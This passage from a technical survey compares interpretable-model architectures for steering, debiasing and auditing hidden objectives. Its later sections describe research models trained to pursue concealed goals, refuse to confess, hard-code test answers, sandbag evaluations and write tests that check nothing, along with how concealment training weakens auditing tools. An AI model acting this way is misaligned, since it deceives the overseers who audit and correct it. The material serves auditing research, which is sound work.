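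The researchers also steered text towards 17 topics by strengthening senses that favour topic words. This controlled the topic at least as well as PPLM, a slower gradient-based method, did on a transformer. But the unmodified transformer scored higher than the Backpack on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text.

*Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) extends the architecture by allowing negative weights, so that a context can suppress a sense. In models with 64 senses per word, the number of senses whose similarities correlate above 0.6 with human judgements rose from 8 to 37. More specialised senses should make edits more precise, but word-similarity scores don't measure the precision of edits. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) applies sense vectors to document ranking, where a biased sense could affect which results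 a user sees first.

### Experts that can be removed

In a mixture of experts, a router scores the experts for each token and runs only the $K$ with the highest scores:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}(r(x))} g_i\, E_i(x).$$

Here $r(x)$ gives the router's scores, $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ is its weight. If each expert handled one subject, deleting an expert would remove its subject without affecting the rest of the model. In *MONET: Mixture of monosemantic experts for transformers* (2025), Park, Ahn and colleagues try to build experts of this kind. A test of such a deletion has to measure accuracy on related subjects as well as the removed one, because an expert that looks specialised may also have other functions.

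*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes training a model so that hazardous knowledge can be removed, instead of relying on experts to specialise on their own. The method adds new experts to an existing model and uses the router and restricted gradient updates to concentrate hazardous knowledge, such as biosecurity material, in them. The developer removes these experts before release. The procedure also includes a light unlearning step to clear any hazardous knowledge left in the original parameters.

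### Neurons tied to concepts

Concept-bottleneck language models get their named units from supervision. Sun and colleagues connect concept neurons to the output through a final linear layer. To steer towards sport, they set the "sport" neuron to a high value and check whether the text changes accordingly. As detectors, the neurons came within 1% of the accuracy of a Llama 3 8B model finetuned to classify concepts. The finetuned model is a strong baseline for detection, but AxBench showed that good detectors can steer badly, so detection and steering need separate scores.

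*TopK Language Models* (2025) steers with unnamed neurons in a model that limits how many can be active. The researchers picked neurons that respond to a narrow range of meanings and amplified them after the opening "Once upon a time,". Amplifying a neuron associated with work made the story focus much more on work. They give example texts, which show that a single neuron can steer the output but not how often this works.

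### Concept slots in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is Guide Labs' diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. Its concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer and splits the transformer's final state $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

The first sum covers 33,732 named concepts, each with an activation $k_i$ and a learned direction $K_i$. The second covers 101,196 concepts that the model learned without names. The residual $\varepsilon$ contains whatever the two sums leave out.

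Guide Labs steers by adding a concept's direction to the transformer's activations at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. It scales the direction so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is the same for every concept. Most of this intervention happens in ordinary transformer layers, before the concept module, which makes it similar to AxBench's method of adding an SAE latent's direction.

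Suppression also needs a correction at the output. Subtracting a concept's contribution lowers the scores of related tokens but raises the scores of tokens that point in the opposite direction. For example, removing a concept for academic publishing promoted the unrelated words "problem" and "breakpoints". Guide Labs therefore subtracts only the positive contributions.

The company published a first steering test in February 2026. Across 100 concepts, steering raised a judge's concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 (out of 2) and lowered the text quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The test had no prompting baseline, but the August technical report included one, on 72 concepts.

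| Checkpoint and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Even in the developer's own results, steering scored slightly below prompting overall. The prompting score comes from the earlier checkpoint and might also have improved with further training. Guide Labs also averaged each rating across responses before taking the harmonic mean, which raises the scores. For example, one response rated 2 and 0 and another rated 0 and 2 would together score 1, although neither is any good. When the company combined the ratings for each response first, as AxBench does, the final model scored 0.963. AxBench also rates whether a response follows the instruction, so its scores are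 not directly comparable.

Steering with built-in directions was unreliable in the pretrained model, where about a third of the less frequent concepts never activated at any strength. Guide Labs then added short training phases that rewarded the model for activating an injected concept and for predicting words typical of it. In a smaller trial, these phases raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139 and concept score from 1.208 to 1.244, with little change in benchmark accuracy. A dense model could be trained similarly using its SAE's directions, so a fair comparison would include this training for both models or for neither.

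Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) claims a larger effect on safety. On prompts from a set covering weapons, self-harm and manipulation, suppressing concepts and steering responses cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. The company says this beat finetuning on 10,000 examples, but the finetuned model was a LLaMA 8B, not Steerling. One of the two methods copies the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the prompt. Applying it to every prompt would probably make the model refuse harmless requests too. The post doesn't report how often the model refused harmless prompts, or whether it lost fluency or capability.

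A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* likens the module to an SAE placed before the output layer, and warns that the labelled concepts might have no causal effect on the model's decisions. This is a reasonable concern because Guide Labs defines the residual as $\varepsilon = h - \sum_i k_i K_i - \sum_j u_j U_j$. Before any edit, $\bar h$ therefore equals $h$ whatever the concept activations are, even if every label is wrong. The steering results are better evidence that many of the directions have the intended effect.

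### SHIFT on the dense side

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. They trained a classifier on Pythia 70M's activations for biographies of male professors and female nurses only, and tested it on a balanced set.

The researchers first found the 67 latents that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. They read the texts on which each latent fired, judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession, and set those 55 to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still set to zero.

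| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
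| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy.

The person doing the editing never saw labels that separated gender from profession. Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with the dense model's neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. A natively sparse model might remove this obstacle, but the table doesn't include one.

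Bias in Bios turned out to be an easy test. An Alignment Forum post, *shift relies on token level features to de bias bias in bios*, found that deleting only the 10 latents from the SAE just after the embedding layer gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, nearly as good as deleting all 55. Removing pronouns and titles from the biographies and training a classifier on an early layer gave 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group. The test therefore can't show that SAEs separate anything more abstract than gendered words. But deleting words requires knowing the shortcut in advance, while a person reading latents could discover it.

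A task that depends on single words would also favour Backpacks, because their sense vectors belong to single words.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used a larger model and a harder criterion. They deleted SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B and checked whether the model could still recognise demographic groups from names. Deleting latents chosen by their estimated effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without lowering recognition. For bias about education, deleting latents chosen by correlation worked better. The best selection rule depends on the bias, so testing only one may underestimate what SAE latents can do.

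### Why these results can't be ranked

The table puts the reductions on one scale by showing what share of the gap between the starting value and the ideal value each edit closed.

| Edit | Model | Measure | Change | Share removed | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack sense 10 | 170M Backpack | Pronoun ratio | 4.34 to 2.16 | 65% | Inspecting senses, fitting a strength per profession |
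| SHIFT with retraining | Pythia 70M | Gender accuracy | 87.4% to 52.0% | 95% | Judging 67 latents |
| Steerling concept control | Steerling-8B | Harmful outputs | 80% to 29% | 64% | Choosing concepts or a target response, after automated concept labelling of the training data |

The SHIFT and Backpack figures measure different things, so SHIFT's apparent lead doesn't show that it works better. Even for a single edit, the share of bias removed depends on how bias is measured. The Backpack edit lowers the average ratio between the two pronouns' probabilities from 4.34 to 2.16, which removes 65% of the bias if bias is the ratio's distance from 1. If every prompt had the average ratio, the favoured pronoun's share of the probability given to "he" and "she" would fall from 81% to 68%. Measured as that share's distance from 50%, the edit would remove 41% of the bias.

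The base models also differ in size, training data and initial bias, and the tasks differ too. A classifier can stop using gender while the language model underneath it still predicts stereotyped pronouns. The difference in supervision may matter most. In SHIFT, a person judged a few dozen latents, while Guide Labs used automated concept labels on more than a trillion tokens of training text. None of the comparisons gave both architectures the same number of labels and the same amount of time.

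### A direct debiasing test

A direct test would apply the same task to a standard model and an interpretable model with matched loss. The Backpack study is an easy starting point because its 170M Backpack and 124M transformer had perplexities of 20.1 and 20.2 on the same text, a difference of about 0.005 nats. Researchers would need to add SAEs to the transformer. The small autoregressive models that Guide Labs trained with and without a concept module for its scaling study could supply a second pair.

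The dataset should contain a shortcut that perfectly predicts the label in the training set but not in the test set. Researchers should first try deleting the obvious words, and keep the dataset only if this fails to fix the classifier. They should apply the same rule to both models. People who don't know the shortcut would then read each model's units and choose which to edit, with the same amount of time for each model and no access to balanced labels.

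The experiment should edit the same numbers of units in each arm, for example 1, 4, 16 and 64. Testing only one unit would put dense neurons at a disadvantage, since *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) found that editing 64 neurons of a dense model steers about as well as changing its whole activation vector. In a Backpack, sense 10 of "nurse" and sense 10 of "CEO" are separate vectors, so editing one sense for each of 40 professions should count as 40 units, even though one SAE latent might cover them all.

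Researchers should also test each edit at a range of strengths, because a single fixed strength could make either model look worse than it is. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), the range of strengths that produced fluent text differed between concepts, and steering too hard made Llama 3.1 8B repeat itself.

For a classifier, the share of bias removed is

$$R = \frac{G_{\text{before}} - G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{before}} - 0.5},$$

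where $G$ is gender accuracy, or its equivalent for another shortcut. The remaining bias should be reported too, because the two models may start at different levels.

Removing a harmful shortcut raises profession accuracy on the balanced test set, which can hide damage the edit does to useful information. Researchers can measure that damage by testing a second classifier, trained on balanced data, under the same edit. The shortcut does little to improve this classifier's accuracy during training, so any accuracy it loses under the edit comes from damage to useful information. To measure fluency, researchers would apply the edit while the language model writes ordinary text, then record the rise in prediction loss and the change in a judge's fluency rating.

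Plotting $R$ against each kind of damage gives a curve for each model. If one model's curve shows less damage at every level of bias removed, its units work better for removing this shortcut. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much bias must be removed.

#### The linear-erasure baseline

Both models also need a baseline that uses no readable units. With labels for gender, researchers can compute the difference between the average activations for the two groups, $d = \mu_{\text{f}} - \mu_{\text{m}}$, and remove that direction from every activation:

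$$x' = x - \frac{d \cdot x}{d \cdot d}\, d.$$

The difference between the group averages then becomes $d - d = 0$. When the averages are equal, no linear classifier trained on squared error or logistic loss can do better than one that ignores the activations. LEACE, a 2023 method, achieves the same result while changing the activations as little as possible.

The labels have to come from balanced data. In a training set of male professors and female nurses, the gender direction is also the profession direction, so erasing one would erase both. Marks and colleagues point out that nearly all earlier methods for removing shortcuts need labels that separate the two. Erasure needs these labels and SHIFT does not, so erasure is a reference for what is possible with more supervision, not an equal competitor. If erasure beats editing units in both models, someone who already has the labels doesn't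 need readable units. The remaining advantage of readable units would be that they help people find shortcuts nobody had thought to label.

#### Whether the bias returns

Deleting a unit may not remove the information it represents, because each architecture can preserve that information in a different way. A Backpack's transformer still reads the original profession word, so the weights $\alpha$ can favour gendered senses of other words. In an SAE, the reconstruction error may still contain the deleted concept. In a layer that keeps only its eight strongest neurons, silencing one before the selection lets the ninth-strongest fire, and that neuron may respond to the same cue.

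If a program deletes concept $c$ in Steerling and then recomputes the residual from its definition, the new residual is $\varepsilon + k_c K_c$, which adds the deleted term back and leaves $\bar h$ unchanged. The edit therefore takes effect only if the residual is held at its original value. Even then, unnamed concepts may carry some of the information in the deleted concept, because the training penalty discourages only linear dependence between the named and unnamed parts.

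Retraining the classifier on the biased data with the edit in place is a good way to check whether the edit removed gender information. Gender still predicts every training label, so training strongly favors using any trace of it that remains. SHIFT passed this check on Bias in Bios, where gender accuracy fell further during retraining, from 54.0% to 52.0%. The check should be repeated in both models after every edit and after the linear erasure. It should use a small nonlinear classifier as well as a linear one, because linear erasure removes only the information a linear classifier can use.

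A language model that generates text needs another check, because it can reintroduce a stereotype based on words it has already written. Researchers can swap the names or pronouns in a prompt and measure whether the continuation changes in ways it shouldn't, such as giving a different salary for the same job. They should use prompts that were not used to choose the units. A model may still identify a name as usually female, as Gemma could after Shan and Mueller's edits. A probe that recovers gender is therefore a reason to run the swap test, but is not by itself evidence of bias.

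## Auditing games run on standard models

Debiasing tests use datasets that researchers already know contain a shortcut. An auditor of a finished model must find out, more broadly, whether it has any goals its developer didn't intend. For most models nobody knows the answer, so nobody can score the audit. In an auditing game, researchers deliberately give a model such a goal and hide it from the auditors, who may be people or AI agents. Researchers can then test whether an SAE helps by comparing how often auditors succeed with and without one.

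These games test whether auditors can think of the right hypothesis themselves. The earlier experiments don't test this, because a circuit study starts from a chosen behaviour and AxBench supplies the concept. In a game, a well-labelled latent is useful only if it leads auditors to the right hypothesis.

### The reward-model game

The best-known game comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a response, and developers use its scores to train language models. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and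 to conceal its objective.

The researchers tested whether the model had learned an objective or only a list of habits. They used flaws in reward models that the documents described but the later training did not include. The model exploited those flaws too, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models favour.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the objective, and three of them found it. Their techniques included reading SAE latents, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and searching the training data. The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

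The result shows that auditors can find a planted objective, but it doesn't isolate what the SAE contributed. Teams with an SAE could also search the training data, where documents described the flaws outright. The pattern could also be luck, because if access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, it would be the team with the least access a quarter of the time. The researchers later compared eight techniques on the same model, but they already knew its objective, so the comparison can't show that a technique would have led them to it.

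### AuditBench

Auditing games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because the auditors can't play again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They planted 14 behaviours in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it (example conversations or synthetic documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models in total.

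The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each tool had 16 runs per model, for a total of 896.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. One made the audited model continue a reply the tool had started (prefilling), which raised success to 51.6%. Another made the audited model write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%), and the third made it continue plain text with no chat format (58.0%). None of these tools reads activations. The SAE gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

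The SAE did help with one model, which was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE. Active latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about specific policies. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the prompting tools, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about activations in plain language.

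In another case, the agent failed to use relevant evidence from the SAE. The model had learned to pass impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The SAE results included latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic coding questions. Some of the SAE's poor results may therefore reflect the agent's limitations, and a stronger agent or an experienced person might learn more from the same latents.

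The setup also limited what the SAE could reveal. Goodfire had trained it on the original Llama model, so it may have no latent for something added when the behaviour was planted. The agent saw only latents from one layer that fired on 50 fixed prompts, and automatic filters had removed any latents that looked like noise. A behaviour that appears only in certain situations might not show up on those prompts.

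Tools that use a model's internals helped or hurt depending on how the researchers had trained the model. On models with behaviours planted through documents and the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, which also penalised examples of confessions, the same tools did worse than chat alone by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

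### Eliciting secret knowledge

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) set a narrower task, in which the auditor is a small language model that is told what kind of secret to look for.

| Secret | Audited model | Auditor's task |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold", that the model gives hints about | Gemma 2 9B | Name the word in one guess |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | State the instruction in five guesses |
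| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | Choose male or female |

An SAE can have many active latents on a prompt, and some of them fire on almost any text. To pick informative ones, the researchers scored each latent $f$ by

$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \bar a_f \,\log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $\bar a_f$ is its average activation at the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is the share of all tokens on which it fires. A latent with an average activation of 2 that fires on one token in a thousand scores 13.8. One with an average activation of 10 that fires on half of all tokens scores only 6.9.

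On ordinary prompts, SAE latents improved the auditor's guesses in most settings, as did the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into likely next tokens. Cywiński and colleagues also ran both tools on the original models, before any secret had been planted. The output from those models did not help the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original Llama could already partly decode. The useful information therefore came mainly from the planted secret rather than from the tools' general descriptions of the prompt.

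When the auditor instead asked about the secret directly, prefilling and having the model write the user's side succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the encoded instruction. SAEs and the logit lens also beat the baseline for those two secrets, but by less. Almost no method worked well for the secret word. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it.

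The written descriptions of its latents also limited the SAE. Giving the auditor tokens instead, such as those closest to a latent's direction, generally worked better. That may be specific to this task, since two of the three secrets amount to a single word.

### Comparing an SAE with the same questions alone

A tool that reads activations can look useful when a well-chosen question would have revealed as much. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a test around this problem. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$, $D$ the questions and answers the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, and $W$ the tool's output. The best possible improvement in accuracy from the tool satisfies

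$$\mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}(D,V) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)},$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the decision beyond everything else the auditor knows. If a tool adds 0.02 nats of information, it can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, however well the auditor uses it.

The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow hidden rules for making decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input had ten fields, including colour and horsepower, and each rule depended on one to four of them. A third of the models explained their rule correctly, a third gave no explanation, and a third described a false rule. The auditor, a pipeline of two language models, saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Every tool ran on the same ten inputs, and the auditor's instructions stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy came from the tool's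 output.

When models explained their decisions correctly, prompting did at least as well as every tool that used the models' internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, methods based on gradients, which measure how strongly each field affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Neither SAE latents nor circuits built from transcoders gave a reliable benefit, although the researchers had used gradients to select the latents.

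Zhong and colleagues attributed the problem to the fact that scores from many of the tools mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input. For example, a latent can correctly indicate that a car is red even when colour has no effect on the decision. Gradients better reflected which fields determined the answer.

This is stronger evidence about the SAE's contribution than the reward-model game provides, because the auditor had the same information with and without the SAE. But the models are small, and a rule about ten listed fields is much simpler than an objective that could affect any conversation.

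### SAEs in the sandbagging game

Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run largely by the UK AI Security Institute, in which auditors were given five models, two of which underperformed on certain evaluations. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

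The auditors did not use SAEs during the game, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, researchers who knew the answers applied Goodfire's public SAE to the two sandbagging models, both based on Llama 3.3 70B. The most active latents included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. Such latents were less common in the original Llama. In one of the sandbagging models, a latent labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect fired more on evaluations than in ordinary chat.

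That latent only weakly tracked how much the model underperformed, and it wasn't among the most active latents, which an auditor would probably read first. The original Llama, which wasn't sandbagging, would also have looked suspicious, because its most active latent on the evaluations was labeled as being about refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. The auditors had no access to the original model during the game, so they could not have checked whether such latents were normal.

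Taylor and colleagues remained "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped. The follow-up can't settle this, because people who know which models are sandbagging can easily find latents that seem to fit.

Training worked better than any attempt to interpret the models. After fine-tuning on a single correct answer from an evaluation, the sandbagging models performed at full strength on that evaluation. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it restored hidden ability more reliably than it identified the sandbagging models.

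### How the planting affects the result

Cywiński and colleagues had to retrain some of their models because tools that read activations performed unrealistically well on an earlier version. Training on a small, narrow dataset had left traces of the secret word throughout the model's activations. They fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat data.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much such choices matter. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. For each behaviour, they adjusted the training so that most versions showed it about equally often. The versions still differed widely in how easily four interpretability tools could reveal the behaviour. Models were often harder to read when the researchers had mixed the behaviour into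 an original training stage instead of adding it afterwards. Mixing it in is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises in practice. SAEs produced "little valid signal", so the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the models from that study. The logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. They did not establish the same relationship for SAEs. Still, an SAE's score in a game could be too high because of leftover traces or too low because of damage, and readers can't tell which from the success rate alone. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their models for damage and found that the models kept about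 95% of the original's performance at following instructions.

Studying behaviour that nobody planted avoids both problems. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising responses in ordinary models and edited the prompts to find what caused them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

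An AI agent then saw the original response and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Neither SAE latents with their descriptions nor the other two tools that read activations improved the agent's predictions. This result held for both audited models in the main test and for agents from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to spot because they add something foreign to the model's activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. Natural behaviours usually depend on something already in the prompt. Here the agent could already see the words "max" and "min", but needed to learn that they caused the error. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

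This test covered single responses rather than objectives that affect a whole model, and the agent could only read activations. Changing a latent and watching the effect might reveal the connection, but the researchers excluded such experiments because doing them is close to running the edit itself. The result therefore provides little evidence about SAEs as tools for intervening on a model.

### What the games leave untested

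In these games, SAE latents can point auditors towards a planted behaviour, but strong prompting methods usually did better where researchers compared the two. In the more controlled tests, the SAE gave no reliable benefit. Most of these tests used an SAE trained on the model before researchers planted the behaviour, so an SAE trained on the audited model might do better.

None of these studies audited a natively interpretable model, so they can't show whether native units would have helped more. Weight-sparse models might help where the SAEs fell short, because an auditor can follow their few connections from a cause to its effect. But native units could also describe the input without showing what determines the answer, and an objective could be spread across too many of them to notice. Auditors can prompt native models too, so the units would have to reveal something that prompting doesn't.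 Testing this requires planting the same objective in both kinds of model and giving their auditors equal access and time.

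## Design of an auditing game across architectures

The game would plant the same objective in a dense model and a natively interpretable model of equal capability, then have auditors look for it in each. Most of the procedure can come from existing auditing games, but the natively interpretable model adds new problems. The first is how to train the objective into it without destroying the property that makes it interpretable.

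### Four arms

| Arm | Model | What the auditors can use |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, no tools | dense | prompts and outputs |
| Dense, SAE | dense | the same, plus SAE latents |
| Native, no tools | native | prompts and outputs |
| Native, own units | native | the same, plus the model's units |

Karvonen and colleagues judge a tool in an auditing game by its uplift, the gain over an auditor without the tool. With $P$ for the share of audits that succeed, the main outcome here is the difference between two uplifts:

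$$D = (P_{\text{native, units}} - P_{\text{native, none}}) - (P_{\text{dense, SAE}} - P_{\text{dense, none}}).$$

Suppose auditors without tools succeed in 70% of audits on the native model and 40% on the dense model. Native units raise the first rate to 80%, and the SAE raises the second to 60%. The SAE added 20 percentage points and the native units added 10, so the native model's final rate is higher only because that model was easier to audit without tools.

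A pilot should also check that auditors without tools succeed in roughly a third to a half of audits. If they already succeed in 95%, no tool can raise the success rate much.

### Code behaviours as a first stage

The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues handle only Python, so researchers can't give them an objective such as flattering users. But they could learn a bad coding habit, as some larger models have. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a version of the open model OLMo 3 that learned to subvert coding tests, for instance by creating objects that count as equal to anything or by ending the program early.

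Small models need simpler behaviours. One candidate is writing tests that check nothing. Inside functions whose names begin with "test_", the model would complete "assert total ==" with "total", so the test always passes. Elsewhere it would complete comparisons normally. Other candidates could alter tasks that the weight-sparse models already do, for example by having the model open a file for writing when the code calls for reading. Researchers should keep only behaviours that both models can learn, and report how many they dropped.

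These behaviours are conditional rules rather than goals. Researchers can use held-out cases to test whether a model has learned something broader than one phrase. For example, if the training data contain only "assert" statements, they can test whether the model also completes "self.assertEqual(total," with "total". The two models should generalise to a similar degree; otherwise one group of auditors will be looking for a narrow rule and the other for a broad one.

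The models can't chat, so auditors without tools would write the beginnings of programs and read the continuations and their probabilities.

### Planting without breaking the native constraint

The usual way of planting a behaviour would destroy weight sparsity. Sheshadri and colleagues used LoRA, which adds the product of two small matrices to each weight matrix:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

The product is usually nonzero everywhere, so a matrix with one nonzero weight in a thousand would become fully dense.

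Ordinary finetuning has the same effect unless researchers keep only the largest weights after every update, as in pretraining. Even then, new connections would rarely form, because a weight at zero is reset to zero unless a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. With the Adam optimiser, an update usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate. Sheshadri and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002. If the smallest weight kept were 0.01, a hypothetical value, the change needed would be 500 times the learning rate. Finetuning would therefore mostly adjust existing connections, and the model would have to implement the objective using them.

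Researchers could instead allow extra nonzero weights for a while and then gradually remove them. Or they could mix the planting data into the last part of pretraining for both models, which keeps the constraint in force throughout but requires a separate long training run for each objective. That is probably feasible with models this small.

Whichever method they choose, researchers should extract the circuit for an unrelated task, such as closing strings, before and after planting. If that circuit has grown a lot, planting has damaged the model's readability.

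More is known about how finetuning changes circuits in dense models than in weight-sparse ones. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* reports that finetuning on mathematical tasks left a circuit's nodes largely the same but changed its edges significantly. If weight-sparse models behave similarly, analysts would have to look for a planted objective in the connections, and labels given to the neurons before finetuning might reveal little.

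An activation-sparse model has a different weakness. Finetuning can't remove its TopK gate, which is part of the architecture, but the objective may be learned in the attention layers, which have no such gate. Researchers can check this by copying only the finetuned attention weights into the original model. If the resulting model shows most of the behaviour, MLP neurons may be the wrong place to look. Freezing the attention weights while planting the objective would force it into the MLPs but make the game easier for the native arm than a real audit.

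### Matching the planted behaviour

The same examples should be used to plant the behaviour in both models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gives a usable mix of 90% ordinary data and 10% data related to the behaviour, including near misses that should not trigger it. About 5% of all examples contain the trigger. For the empty test, near misses could include "assert" statements in functions with names like "latest_price", which contain "test_" but don't begin with it.

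The ordinary data help preserve other abilities, but they don't reliably hide the objective. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, mixing in unrelated data clearly lowered an activation oracle's accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

#### Strength and rarity

Training on the same data can instill a behaviour more strongly in one model than in the other. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until nearly all versions of a behaviour were within 6 percentage points of a reference version. A comparison across architectures could use the same examples for both models and adjust the learning rate and the number of passes through the examples. It should match the models on the average probability of the planted answer, because a model that always outputs its most likely token gives the same output whether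 that token has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

Researchers also have to match how often the behaviour appears where it shouldn't. Wang and colleagues, who proposed standards for planted models, measure the rate $r$ on prompts with the trigger and the rate $r_c$ on matching prompts without it. If a fraction $f$ of ordinary prompts contain the trigger, the behaviour appears on a share

$$f r + (1-f)\, r_c$$

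of them, assuming that the rates carry over to ordinary prompts. Take $f = 1\%$ and $r = 80\%$. With $r_c = 0.14\%$, the average in Szablewski and colleagues' trained models, an auditor who reads 100 random outputs has a 61% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With $r_c = 1\%$, their maximum, the chance is 84%. A difference that looks negligible in a table of training results could therefore decide the audit.

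#### Depth

Two models can show a planted behaviour equally often even though one would lose it much sooner with further training. One sign of how deeply a model has learned the behaviour is whether it generalises to held-out cases. Another is how well it persists, which researchers can measure by finetuning a copy of each model on clean code and counting the examples needed to halve the behaviour's rate. This measure is rough because the two architectures may also learn from clean code at different speeds.

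Matching strength, generalisation and persistence all at once may be impossible. If so, researchers could plant each behaviour at several strengths, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend for other reasons, and compare audits first at equal strength and then at equal persistence. If the better route differs between the two comparisons, the result depends on how deeply each model learned the objective.

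#### Damage from planting

Planting can make two models unequal even if they had the same loss beforehand. Wang and colleagues retested 80 of the small models trained to follow hidden decision rules and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Retraining them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, instead of on correct answers alone, restored much of the lost quality. For code models, researchers should measure the loss on clean code again after planting and match the models again.

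Wang and colleagues also reduce damage by averaging the finetuned weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}.$$

Averaging two versions of a weight-sparse model can make it less sparse. If each version has a million nonzero weights and they share 900,000 positions, the average has 1.1 million nonzero weights. Researchers would have to keep the positions fixed during planting, or remove the extra weights and measure the behaviour again.

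### When to train the SAE

Finetuning can change SAE latents more than it changes the underlying activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) finetuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and analyzed it with SAEs trained before the finetuning. After 2,000 examples of a language-inference task, activations in a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the latents' similarity had fallen to 0.557. In an early layer, the latents' similarity was 0.874.

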